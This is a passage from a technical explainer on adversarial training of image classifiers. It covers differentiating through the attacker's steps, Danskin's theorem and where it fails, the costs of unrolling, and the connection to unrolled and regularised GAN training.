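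The budget causes another difficulty, since f_φ usually isn't zero when the attacker's best perturbation lies at the edge of the budget. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives an implicit gradient for this case. It simplifies the attacker's problem to maximising the linear approximation of the loss around a starting perturbation z, minus ‖δ − z‖²/(2σ), within the budget. One plain gradient step from z, followed by clipping, solves this problem exactly. A small change in θ then changes the perturbation only at pixels where it is strictly inside its limits.

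They also treat the loss as having no curvature in the pixels, which is roughly true of ReLU networks away from the kinks. The correction is then σ · f_θδ · H · f_δ, where H zeroes the entries for pixels at their limits. Apart from H, this is the gradient of Hamm and Mehra's penalty after the attacker's move. At ε = 8/255, the stated settings of their method, Fast-BAT, imply σ ≈ 19.6, but the update multiplies f_θδ · H · f_δ by only 0.1, about one two-hundredth of that. Any benefit in their experiments therefore comes from a small adjustment in the direction of the correction, not from following the total derivative.

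### Memory and computing time

The recurrence for D_k runs forwards alongside the attack, but it has to carry a matrix with one entry for every pair of classifier and attacker variables. Reverse mode avoids the matrix. It starts with h = f_θ(θ, φ_K) and a = f_φ(θ, φ_K), then works back from the last attacker step to the first:

h ← h + σ · f_θφ(θ, φ_k) · a

a ← (I + σ · f_φφ(θ, φ_k)) · a.

Both lines use the old a, and at the end h is the total derivative. Every quantity is now a vector, but the computation needs all the earlier φ_k. Shaban and colleagues compare the costs as follows, where p is the number of classifier parameters, q is the number of attacker variables, and the unit of time is one attacker step:

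| Method | Extra time, up to a constant | Extra memory, up to a constant | Derivative of the K-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | p·K | p·q | Exact |
| Reverse | K | q·K | Exact |
| Reverse with checkpoints | K, with twice the constant | q·√K | Exact |
| Reverse through the last R steps | R | q·R | Approximate |

Checkpointing stores only some of the φ_k and recomputes the rest. For a million classifier parameters and a 40-step attack on one MNIST image, forward mode stores 784 million numbers and reverse mode about 31,000. The reverse-mode figure counts only the perturbations. Standard software also stores the network's intermediate values for every attacker step, which usually take up far more memory.

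Each attacker step also needs Hessian-vector products, which Zuo and colleagues approximate by finite differences. They compute the loss gradient at φ_k + sa and φ_k − sa, for a small number s, and divide the difference by 2s. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both players, so two passes are enough to compute both products in the reverse recurrence. These two extra passes per attacker step raise the total for K-step adversarial training from K + 1 to 3K + 1, or from eight to 22 for a seven-step attack. Zuo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the correction adds no significant overhead.

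Fast-BAT differentiates through only one attacker step, yet an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 61.4 seconds, compared with 23.1 seconds for Wong and colleagues' fast training on the same graphics card. On Tiny-ImageNet, the times were 572.4 and 284.6 seconds. Part of the difference comes from an extra gradient step that Fast-BAT uses to choose z.

Truncation, which works back through only the last R steps, saves time and memory. Shaban and colleagues proved that its error is at most a constant times (1 − σα)^R if f is strongly concave in φ, with curvature at least α in every direction, and σ is small enough. In the quadratic example, 1 − σα is 0.8, so the last ten steps provide 89% of the full response. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a similar bound. With R = 1, truncation needs no f_φφ and gives exactly the one-step total derivative from the start of this section.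 Hamm and Mehra's correction likewise covers only the latest step of their attack network, even though the network's weights are the result of many steps.

Deep classifiers don't meet the condition for this bound. Cross-entropy is convex in the perturbation on each linear piece of a ReLU network, so multiplying by I + σ · f_φφ preserves or amplifies the effects of early steps instead of damping them, at least until clipping stops the pixels from moving. Shaban and colleagues have another bound that requires concavity only around the last steps, but it contains a factor of 2^(K−R+1), which exceeds two billion for K = 40 and R = 10. They also proved that truncated training can reach an exact stationary point even with R = 1, if the direct gradient f_θ doesn't interfere strongly with the correction. This condition holds automatically when the outer loss depends on θ only through the inner solution,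 as in many hyperparameter problems. It doesn't hold automatically in adversarial training, where f_θ is usually the main part of the gradient.

*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) avoids truncation error. It estimates the total derivative from the loss's slopes along random directions in θ, which forward mode can compute without storing the whole matrix D_k. The estimate is correct on average, but sampling adds noise that generally grows with the number of parameters.

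Truncation can even improve accuracy if the aim is to approximate the implicit gradient. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, studied why D_K can at first move away from its limit while φ_K is already approaching the maximum. If each step shrinks the distance to the maximum by at least a factor ρ, they bound the error in D_K by

ρ^K · (error in D_0) + K · ρ^(K−1) · Γ · ‖φ_0 − φ*‖,

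where Γ is large when the second derivatives change quickly with φ. With ρ = 0.9, the factor K · ρ^(K−1) rises from 1 to about 3.9 after nine or ten steps, and it takes 35 steps to fall below 1 again. Early steps cause the problem because they use second derivatives from far away from the maximum. Leaving them out of the backward calculation reduces the error as well as the memory. Starting from the previous φ also helps by making ‖φ_0 − φ*‖ smaller, so a universal perturbation or an attack network should suffer less from this effect than PGD with random starts.

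Computing the implicit gradient doesn't require storing the attacker's path, but it does require solving a linear system with the matrix f_φφ. The conjugate gradient method solves it with one Hessian-vector product per iteration. If the largest curvature is κ times the smallest, Shaban and colleagues give an error of order (1 − 1/√κ)^R after R iterations, compared with (1 − 1/κ)^R for truncated unrolling. For κ = 100 and R = 20, these factors are 0.12 and 0.82. This advantage assumes the attacker has already reached the maximum.

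Both approaches need access to the attacker's calculations. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) removed this requirement in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* by changing one classifier parameter at a time, rerunning the attack, and measuring how its output changes. A full sweep over d parameters takes d + 1 attacks, so a network with ten million parameters would need about ten million attacks per sweep.

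When the attack is differentiable, a simpler alternative to unrolling is to spend the same computing time on a longer attack. Ablin and colleagues estimate that unrolling typically takes two to three times as long as the attack alone. If the attacker converges at a steady rate, running two to three times as many steps without unrolling gives an equally good or better gradient, and the steps don't have to be stored. In an optimal-transport problem, they found that unrolling was more accurate for a given number of inner steps but took longer to reach a given accuracy.

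The comparison changes when random batches make the attacker's steps noisy. For a strongly concave problem with a fixed step size σ, the error levels off however many steps the attacker takes, at an amount proportional to √σ without the correction and to σ with unrolling. There is therefore a stronger case for using the correction with an attack network trained on random batches than with PGD, which computes the exact gradient for each image. However, an attack network's loss is unlikely to be strongly concave in its weights.

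## When does the added term vanish?

Most adversarial training leaves out the correction term. The program computes an adversarial image, treats it as a constant, and updates θ on it as it would on an ordinary training example. Mądry and colleagues train this way, as do nearly all the methods in the earlier tables. Leaving out the term saves the memory and time that unrolling takes. If the attacker finds the exact worst case, the gradient is usually correct even without the term, because of Danskin's theorem from the 1960s.

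### Danskin's theorem

The theorem concerns the robust loss F(θ) = max over φ of f(θ, φ). It has three conditions:

- the set of permitted φ is closed and bounded, and doesn't depend on θ;
- f is differentiable in θ for every permitted φ;
- the gradient f_θ is continuous in θ and φ together.

F then has a slope in every direction v, even where it has no gradient. The slope is

F′(θ; v) = max over φ in Φ*(θ) of v · f_θ(θ, φ),

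where Φ*(θ) is the set of all maximisers at θ. If there is only one maximiser, φ*, then F is differentiable at θ and its gradient is f_θ(θ, φ*), which is the gradient with the attack held constant. The theorem doesn't require f to be concave in φ, or even differentiable in φ.

The proof for a single maximiser is short. Move the classifier from θ to θ + tv, for a small positive t, and let φ_t be a maximiser at the new point. The attacker could have kept φ*, so F(θ + tv) is at least f(θ + tv, φ*). The attacker could also have used φ_t at the old point, so F(θ) is at least f(θ, φ_t). Together these give

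f(θ + tv, φ*) − f(θ, φ*) ≤ F(θ + tv) − F(θ) ≤ f(θ + tv, φ_t) − f(θ, φ_t).

As t approaches 0, φ_t approaches φ* because φ* is the only maximiser. Both bounds, divided by t, therefore tend to v · f_θ(θ, φ*), so this is also the slope of F in the direction v.

The formula for the total derivative leads to the same conclusion. Its correction term multiplies the attacker's movement by f_φ, the slope of the loss in the attacker's variables. If the maximiser lies inside the budget, f_φ is zero. With a max-norm budget, a pixel may sit at its limit with a nonzero slope, but a small change in θ leaves it there, so its movement is zero. With a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation can move along the surface of a sphere as θ changes, but f_φ points straight out of the sphere at the maximiser, at right angles to that movement, so the product is zero.

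This argument holds only if the boundary of the attacker's allowed set doesn't depend on θ. For example, suppose f(θ, φ) = φ and the attacker may choose any φ from 0 to θ. The robust loss is then θ, which has slope 1, but the partial derivative f_θ is 0. The slope comes entirely from the attacker's range growing with θ.

The added term may also remain if the two players have different losses. In data poisoning, an attacker (the leader) alters the training data, and the victim (the follower) then trains a network on them. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) gives the total derivative for problems like this, where the leader and follower have different objectives. At the follower's optimum, the slope of the follower's objective is zero, but that of the leader's generally isn't, so the added term remains. The same can happen in the non-zero-sum game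 that Robey and colleagues propose, where the attacker maximises a margin while the classifier minimises cross-entropy. With two classes, the added term still vanishes because cross-entropy depends only on the margin. With more classes, it may remain unless every pixel is at its limit.

### Attackers that fall short

PGD doesn't find exact maximisers, and deep networks don't meet the theorem's other conditions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is approximate, but says adversarial training works well in practice. Liang and colleagues are more worried, noting that a poor inner solution can make the classifier's gradient misleading and that people usually stop the attack early instead of looking for the best perturbation.

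In the earlier example f = −θ² + 5θφ − φ², an attacker who stays at φ = 0 gives the classifier a gradient with the wrong sign. The attacker's task is easier when every pixel of the best perturbation is at the limit set by the budget, because the attacker only has to get the signs right and clipping then puts the perturbation exactly at the maximiser. In logistic regression, one FGSM step is enough to reach it.

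Another difficulty is that PGD may find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that such a point is still the global maximum within some smaller set of perturbations. Applying the theorem to that set shows that the classifier's step lowers the loss on the adversarial example PGD found. But the robust loss is the maximum over the whole perturbation budget, and the same step could still raise the loss at a perturbation outside the smaller set.

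They also note that ReLU and max-pooling layers have kinks, where the loss isn't differentiable. They expect training never to encounter one, because the kinks take up no volume. That assumption is reasonable for randomly chosen points, but an attacker looks for the point with the highest loss, which can lie on a kink. For example, two ReLU units can produce f(θ, φ) = 1 − |φ − θ|. When θ is within the attacker's budget, the best attack is φ = θ, so the robust loss stays at 1 and its slope is zero. An attack that stops just above θ gives f_θ = 1, and one that stops just below gives f_θ = −1. The correction term would cancel these false slopes if the attacker followed the kink as θ moved. So even when the best attack is inside the budget, a nearly perfect attack doesn't always make the correction small.

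Mądry and colleagues' main evidence that none of this matters much is that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they measured the loss under PGD, which is only a lower bound on the robust loss. With a weaker attacker, the loss under attack can be far below the robust loss, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

### One step of three kinds

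How much the classifier loses by ignoring a short attack depends on how the attacker sets the step length. We write g for the attacker's gradient f_φ(θ, φ) at a starting point that doesn't depend on θ.

An FGSM step moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of g. A small enough change in θ doesn't change the signs of g's entries, unless an entry is exactly zero. The perturbation is therefore piecewise constant in θ, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues used this to show that the implicit gradient vanishes in Wong and colleagues' fast adversarial training. The same is true for any number of sign steps, with or without clipping, so backpropagating through the usual PGD attack adds computation but gives a correction of zero.

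Even with a zero derivative, the attacker can respond in jumps, which the gradient doesn't capture. With f(θ, φ) = θφ + φ³ and a budget of 0.5, FGSM from φ = 0 gives φ = 0.5 if θ is positive and φ = −0.5 if θ is negative. As θ falls through zero, the loss under FGSM drops from 0.125 to −0.125. The true worst-case loss stays near 0.125, because φ = 0.5 is still available. Zhang and colleagues think the sign operation makes strong guarantees unlikely for any gradient method on this problem.

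The jumps also complicate the method of Qiu and colleagues, which estimates the attacker's response by rerunning the attack at slightly different values of θ. If the attack uses sign steps from a fixed start, the estimate depends on the size of the change in θ. A very small change usually produces no response, and a larger one gives an average over several jumps.

A normalised step moves a fixed distance ε along the gradient, so φ′ = φ + ε · g/‖g‖. This perturbation does vary smoothly with θ, but only its direction changes. The correction is

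(ε/‖g‖) · f_θφ · P · f_φ(θ, φ′),

where P removes the part of a vector that points along g. At φ′ the gradient is still g plus a change of order ε. Since P removes g completely, only the change is left, and the correction is of order ε². To first order it vanishes.

A plain step, φ′ = φ + σg, is different because its length also depends on θ. Suppose the loss gradient for two pixels is (3, 4), and both ε and σ are 0.1. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.7 for the sign step, 0.5 for the normalised step and 2.5 for the plain step. If training halves the gradient, the first two rises halve, but the third falls to a quarter, because the attacker also moves only half as far. A classifier that treats the attack as constant misses the effect of the shorter step, which is the half of the second-derivative term that the previous section found missing:

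| Attacker's step | Rise in the loss, to first order | Share of the rise's gradient in θ that remains when the attack is held constant | Correction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | ε‖g‖₁ | All | Zero almost everywhere |
| Normalised | ε‖g‖ | All | Order ε² |
| Plain | σ‖g‖² | Half | The other half |

Consider the game f = θφ, with the attacker starting at φ = 0. After a plain gradient step of size σ, the loss is σθ². Its gradient is 2σθ, compared with σθ when the attack is held constant, so the added term supplies exactly half of the gradient. After a sign step of size ε, the loss is ε|θ|. For θ ≠ 0, its gradient is ε · sign(θ) whether or not the attack is held constant, so the added term is zero.

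### Input-gradient regularisation

The second column of the table shows how adversarial training relates to input-gradient regularisation, which trains on clean images and penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. For small perturbations, FGSM training is approximately ordinary training with a penalty of ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient at the clean image. A normalised step corresponds to a penalty on the Euclidean norm of g, and a plain step with the full correction corresponds to a penalty on the square of that norm.

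Computing the penalty's gradient directly takes a Hessian-vector product. Adversarial training approximates that product without second derivatives because, as the expansion in the previous section showed, the classifier's gradient at the altered image already includes it to first order, even when the image is held constant.

The approximation fails when the perturbation is large enough for the loss's curvature to matter. Suppose a logistic-regression classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.01 on a clean image, and the attacker can lower the classifier's score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁ = 3. The first-order penalty predicts a rise in loss of 0.03, but the exact rise is about 0.175, nearly six times as much. The loss gradient is small when the classifier is confidently correct, so the penalty is small even though the attack raises the loss considerably.

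Hamm and Mehra derive their sensitivity penalty for a plain gradient step but train with FGSM. The correction for FGSM is zero almost everywhere, so their penalty can't be part of the total derivative of the loss they train on. It acts as an additional input-gradient penalty, computed at the altered image. Much of the gradient it penalises may be of no use to the attacker, because FGSM has already moved the pixels to the edge of the budget and the attacker can't push them past it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' method, Fast-BAT, leaves pixels at their limits out of its correction. The penalty could still make a classifier more robust by smoothing its loss, but a benefit with FGSM wouldn't be evidence that accounting for the attacker's response helps. The derivation fits better when the attacker is a network whose weights change by plain gradient steps.

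### Ties between perturbations

The discussion so far has assumed a single maximiser. If there are several, a small step against the classifier's gradient at one of them doesn't always lower the robust loss, even if that gradient isn't zero. Mądry and colleagues wrongly claim that it always does, in a corollary to Danskin's theorem, and *TEAM* (2020), which proposes another attack, repeats the claim.

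The error lies in the direction of the step. Let h be the gradient f_θ at the chosen maximiser. The proof applies the theorem to the direction h and finds that F rises there at a rate of at least ‖h‖². It concludes that F must fall in the direction −h. For a function with a gradient, that would follow, but at a tie F has a kink, and it can rise in both directions. The correct slope for a step against h is

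F′(θ; −h) = max over φ in Φ*(θ) of −h · f_θ(θ, φ).

The directional derivative of the worst-case loss along −h is negative only if h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser. A step that lowers the loss at one maximiser can raise it at another.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved the corollary with a counterexample in which the robust loss rises whatever the learning rate. Cevher, a coauthor, gives a very simple counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). He takes f(θ, φ) = θφ with φ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is F(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every φ gives the same loss. If the attacker chooses φ = 1, the classifier's gradient is 1, and a gradient descent step makes θ negative, which raises the robust loss.

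The one-feature classifier from the section on equilibria fails in the same way. At w = 0 every permitted shift of the feature gives the same hinge loss, and the gradient in w depends on which of the tied shifts the attacker picks:

| Feature after the shift | Gradient at w = 0 | New w after a step of size λ | New robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5y | −2.5 | 2.5λ | 1 + 1.25λ |
| y (no shift) | −1 | λ | 1 + 0.5λ |
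| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5y | 0.5 | −0.5λ | 1 + 1.25λ |

Only the shift that reduces the feature to exactly zero leaves the classifier at the correct solution. Every other shift raises the robust loss for any positive λ.

Both examples start at the minimum, where no step could lower the loss, but the corollary also fails elsewhere. Suppose the classifier has two parameters, a and b, and f = a + 2bφ, with φ between −1 and 1. The robust loss is then a + 2|b|. At b = 0, all attacks give the same loss, and lowering a alone would reduce the robust loss. But if the attacker picks φ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2), so a step of size λ lowers a by λ and moves b to −2λ, which raises the robust loss by 3λ.

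The next step shows why this may do little harm. At b = −2λ the only maximiser is φ = −1, the gradient is (1, −2), and the step brings b back to zero while lowering a again. The robust loss falls by 5λ, for a net fall of 2λ over the two steps. This is typical when f is convex in θ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of F, meaning the slope of a plane that touches F at θ and never rises above it. A sufficiently small step against a subgradient brings θ closer to the minimum, even if the loss goes up. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) correctly states that this subgradient is guaranteed to be a gradient only when the maximiser is unique. Deep networks aren't convex in their weights, so in general the gradient at a maximiser isn't guaranteed to be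 even a subgradient.

Exact ties may be rare in deep networks, since the many local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found around each image had similar but not necessarily equal losses. Near-ties can still cause the loss to rise when the classifier takes steps of realistic size. In the two-parameter example, if b is 0.001 instead of zero, the maximiser is unique and a small enough step lowers the loss, but once λ exceeds about 0.0013, the step overshoots and the loss rises.

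### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It finds several adversarial examples for each image, computes a classifier gradient for each resulting version of the batch, and looks for the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest norm, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. It then rescales this average to length 1 and moves the classifier's parameters in the opposite direction. If the gradients at the ties are (1, 2) and (1, −2), this average is (1, 0), so the step lowers a and leaves b unchanged. If the average is zero, as in the one-feature classifier at w = 0, no direction lowers the loss to first order.

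The direction is reliable only if the sampled attacks represent all the maximisers well enough. The method also needs about M(K + 1) backward passes per classifier update for M attacks of K steps each. Ten attacks of seven steps take about 80 passes, compared with eight for ordinary PGD training with seven steps.

Latorre and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, DDi made networks robust faster than PGD training did in the early stages, and that training was more stable. Those networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the statistics of the current batch. PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and the researchers write that current theory can't explain why. According to Cevher's slides, the lack of guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

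Rescaling the gradient to length 1 can also make a model overconfident. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied DDi to text classifiers, attacking the word embeddings during training. On film reviews, the model's average confidence was 99.97% on clean text and 99.91% on adversarial text. Without the rescaling, these figures fell to 96.98% and 86.16%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. Ordinary training with rescaled gradients produced the same overconfidence, so averaging the gradients wasn't the cause. Extreme confidence, like scaled-up logits, can make a model look more robust than it is. These results don't show that the early gains on CIFAR-10 have this cause, but a fair test of DDi would need an attack that ignores the scale of the logits.

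### Large steps with an exact attacker

The robust loss can keep rising at some steps even when the attacker is exact and the classifier is linear. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied logistic regression, whose exact robust loss depends on the attack only through the term ε‖w‖₁ (see the first section). They used every example in each update and a constant step size, and assumed that some linear classifier is correct on all the examples under every permitted perturbation. Earlier work on ordinary logistic regression had found that large steps can speed up training, and that the loss falls steadily after going up and down at first. Feng and Paudice proved that neither the speedup nor the eventual steady fall holds in general for adversarial training. For any budget ε > 0 and any number of steps T, there is a data set on which the robust loss after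 T steps is still above its lowest possible value by an amount that depends only on ε, and rises at infinitely many steps.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Let ε = 0.25, and let the only training example have label +1 and features 0.35 and 0.125. The attacker can reverse the sign of the second feature, so its weight, w₂, should be zero. Write p for the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the wrong class. Each update lowers w₂ by 0.125λp if it is positive and raises it by 0.375λp if it is negative. If w₂ is zero, all shifts of the second feature give the same loss. Feng and Paudice follow the PyTorch convention and set the derivative of |w₂| to zero there, so the update raises w₂ by 0.125λp. The weight therefore keeps crossing zero, and some of these moves raise the robust loss. Because w₁ grows by 0.1λp per step, the loss still trends downwards.

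For a fixed data set and any constant step size, Feng and Paudice prove that the robust loss approaches zero at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is compatible with the other result because the factor in front of 1/t depends on the data. The direction of w also converges to the one with the largest margin under attack, but very slowly. Their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to ln(ln t)/ln t, which is about 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million. They give a data set with two examples on which the distance does shrink at this rate.

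Feng and Paudice also trained neural networks and measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in θ. In ordinary training with step size λ, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/λ, the limit above which gradient descent on a quadratic diverges. In adversarial training, sharpness rose at first, then oscillated and drifted down to a much lower value. They held the adversarial examples constant when measuring sharpness, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation.

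Holding the perturbations φ constant can change the measured sharpness, because the attacker's response may vanish from the gradient of the robust loss F but remain in its curvature. At a maximiser inside the budget where f_φφ is invertible, the curvature of F is f_θθ − f_θφ (f_φφ)⁻¹ f_φθ, the expression from Jin and colleagues' test for a local minimax point. For f = −θ² + 5θφ − φ², the curvature of F is 10.5, while the curvature with φ held constant is −2. Gradient descent on F would diverge there at any step size above about 0.19, and the measured sharpness would not reveal this. When every pixel is firmly at its limit, the two curvatures agree. The low sharpness in these experiments could therefore be a real property of adversarial training, or partly a result of leaving out the attacker's response.

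## How is the corrected update related to unrolled GANs?

GAN researchers were using the total derivative before Hamm and Mehra applied it to classifiers. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained the generator on its loss against a discriminator several steps in the future. With θ for the generator's weights and φ for the discriminator's, one round of their method works as follows:

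1. Copy the discriminator's current weights, so that φ_0 = φ.
2. Take K ascent steps on the copy, φ_{k+1} = φ_k + σ · f_φ(θ, φ_k).
3. Compute the generator's loss against the final copy, f(θ, φ_K), and backpropagate through all K steps to obtain the total derivative in θ. Update the generator with it.
4. Discard the copy and move the real discriminator one ordinary step from its old weights, φ.

With K = 0 this is standard GAN training. As K grows, f(θ, φ_K) approaches the generator's loss against a locally optimal discriminator. In the experiments, the copy takes Adam steps instead of plain gradient steps, and all K steps use the same batch. Drawing a new batch for each step made no significant difference.

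The correction term is meant to prevent mode collapse. Each ordinary generator update moves the generator slightly towards collapse. The correction term counters this by taking into account that, after K more steps, the discriminator would learn to reject whichever image the generator favoured, which would raise the generator's loss.

### Experiments with different numbers of steps

Metz and colleagues first trained a small GAN on points from eight narrow clusters, spaced evenly around a circle. The standard GAN put most of its samples in one cluster and kept moving from one cluster to the next around the circle. With K = 10, the samples soon spread over all eight clusters and training converged. Similarly, a GAN whose generator draws MNIST digits one column at a time cycled through digit-like blobs without unrolling, but appeared to produce all the digits with K = 20.

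Three larger experiments measured the diversity of generated samples. In the first, each image combined three MNIST digits, one per colour channel, and the researchers counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations appeared among 25,600 samples. In the second, the digits had random colours, and they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated colours, which is zero when the two distributions match. In the third, they trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and searched for the noise input that best reproduced each training image, since a generator that has dropped part of the data can't reproduce images from that part.

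| Measure | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit combinations, quarter-size discriminator | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| Digit combinations, half-size discriminator | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |
| Colour divergence, quarter-size networks | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Colour divergence, half-size networks | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| Colour divergence, full-size networks | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
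| CIFAR-10 reconstruction error | 0.0231 | 0.0195 | 0.0200 | 0.0181 |
| Share of CIFAR-10 images this K reproduced best | 0.63% | 22.97% | 15.31% | 61.09% |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small. Metz and colleagues had to shrink the networks to see any effect on the digit combinations, because GANs of a reasonable size produced all 1,000 without unrolling. The CIFAR-10 samples looked about equally good for every K, and only the measurements differed.

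Unrolling a single step helped on CIFAR-10 but made the colours less accurate at all three network sizes, perhaps because it caused oscillations. These mixed results matter for Hamm and Mehra's method, which also corrects for only one step. Increasing the number of steps, K, gave better results overall, but the computation for each generator update grows linearly with K.

### What the correction contributes

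In the networks with K > 0, unlike in the standard GAN, the generator trains against a discriminator that has taken K extra steps, and its gradient includes the correction for those steps. Metz and colleagues separated the two effects on the eight clusters by keeping the extra steps but blocking backpropagation through them. Stable training still needed three steps, whether or not the gradient included the correction. They suspect that the discriminator was almost optimal after each round, in which case Danskin's theorem implies that the correction is close to zero.

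In the next experiment, the generator took five updates for each discriminator update, so the discriminator lagged behind. Training succeeded with five unrolled steps when the gradient included the correction, but needed ten without it. The paper's main text states without qualification that the full method performs better, but the appendix shows a benefit only when the discriminator lags.

The correction halved the number of steps needed, which agrees with the earlier quadratic example. By Ablin and colleagues' estimate, however, five unrolled steps take as long as ten to fifteen ordinary ones, so the correction probably saved no computing time here.

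Metz and colleagues report this comparison only for the eight clusters, so the gains on digits and CIFAR-10 could come mainly from the extra discriminator steps. In robust training, taking extra steps without the correction corresponds to ordinary multi-step adversarial training.

"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" also tested whether older discriminators could replace the look-ahead, by training the generator against several past versions at once. Using the most recent versions didn't visibly improve stability, and using versions further apart in training made it worse. An old discriminator is accurate only near the samples it trained on, so the generator could exploit its errors elsewhere.

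### Which player is which

The generator holds the classifier's place in the min-max problem, although it outputs images as an attack network does. This determines whose gradient includes the correction:

| | Robust training | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Outer player, who minimises over θ | Classifier | Generator |
| Inner player, who maximises over φ | Perturbations or attack network | Discriminator |
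| Player whose gradient includes the correction | Classifier | Generator |
| Player whose steps the correction anticipates | Attacker | Discriminator |
| Player who outputs images | Attacker | Generator |
| Player who classifies images | Classifier | Discriminator |

Research on GANs and research on robust training both use the word "adversarial", and Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, warn readers not to confuse them. Their mathematics overlaps only in the min-max structure. Applying the unrolled GAN method directly to robust training would mean copying an attack network, taking K steps on the copy and backpropagating the classifier's loss through those steps. Unrolling the classifier's steps to improve the attacker would instead solve the maximin problem, in which the attacker commits first.

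Metz and colleagues mention that unrolling could be applied to both players, and cite earlier work in which one-step look-ahead by both made simple matrix games converge. They corrected only the generator, partly because standard training solves the inner maximisation badly. They also note that the discriminator overpowers the generator more often than the reverse, so giving the generator more information may restore some balance. In robust training, the balance depends on the attacker. A weak attack network may lag behind the classifier, while PGD with many steps usually doesn't.

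### Where the analogy fails

A discriminator's weights usually have no fixed limits, so the slope f_φ is zero when the discriminator is optimal, and the sensitivity penalty leaves the GAN's solution unchanged. When an attacker's budget restricts its choice of φ, f_φ isn't zero, and the penalty shifts the classifier's solution. For example, suppose the loss is f(θ, φ) = (θ − 1)²/2 + θφ and the attacker can choose any φ between −0.5 and 0.5. The best classifier is θ = 0.5, where the attacker chooses φ = 0.5, the slope f_φ is 0.5, and the robust loss is 0.375. Adding the sensitivity penalty with γ = 1 moves the classifier to θ = 0.25 and raises the robust loss to about 0.406.

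Labels are also less certain in robust training than in GAN training. A discriminator's labels are always correct because the training program tracks which images came from the generator. Robust training assumes that an altered image keeps its original label, which is reasonable only while the attacker's budget is small enough for the object to remain recognisable. The best possible outcome of the original GAN game is also known in advance, whereas nobody knows the lowest achievable robust loss for CIFAR-10.

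GANs and classifiers also differ in how the loss curves in θ. When the discriminator can't distinguish real from generated images anywhere, every generator has the same loss, so f_θθ is zero at the solution and the generator's loss does nothing to damp oscillations near it. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) uses this lack of curvature in its analysis. A classifier's loss usually has curvature in θ, which may already provide some damping, so a correction that stabilises a GAN could be less useful for a classifier.

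Finally, Metz and colleagues discard the looked-ahead discriminator after each generator update because the real discriminator has to continue training from the weights it had before the lookahead. A PGD attacker has no weights to preserve, since the K steps are the attack itself.

### One unrolled step as a penalty

Hamm and Mehra describe their method as similar to unrolling but simpler. The connection is direct for a single plain gradient step, where the sensitivity penalty with γ = 2σ at the old φ matches the total derivative to first order.

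Nagarajan and Kolter proposed this penalty for GANs. Their generator minimises

f(θ, φ) + η‖f_φ(θ, φ)‖²,

while the discriminator's update stays the same. Their η is half of γ, so the penalty matches one unrolled step when η = σ. They don't restrict it to that value, however. On the eight clusters, they compared η = 0.5 with ten unrolled steps at a step size of 10⁻⁴. The penalised GAN spread its samples over all the clusters quickly, while the unrolled GAN covered a few first and the rest gradually. The penalty weight was 5,000 times the step size, so even allowing for an optimiser like Adam that rescales its steps, the penalty probably did more than imitate one step of the discriminator. Metz and colleagues similarly had some early success with exaggerating the effect of a single unrolled step. Neither result measures how well the gradient anticipates the opponent, since a larger penalty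 also adds damping.

The accompanying theorem guarantees that training converges near a solution at which the generator reproduces the data exactly, if η is less than 1/(2κ), where κ is the largest curvature of the discriminator's objective. The theorem treats training as continuous movement, which approximates very small steps. For ordinary GANs, its conditions already ensure convergence without the penalty, so it shows only that a moderate penalty preserves convergence. The penalty does affect convergence for Wasserstein GANs, whose objective is linear in the discriminator's output. Nagarajan and Kolter show that these can circle the solution forever without the penalty, but converge with it for any positive η under similar conditions.

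### Consensus optimisation

Another method penalises both players. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) define

R = ½(‖f_θ‖² + ‖f_φ‖²).

The generator minimises f + γR and the discriminator maximises f − γR. This is called consensus optimisation because the γR term pushes both players to make both gradients small. The generator's update contains the same term as the sensitivity penalty, γ · f_θφ · f_φ, plus a second term, γ · f_θθ · f_θ, that does not depend on the discriminator's response.

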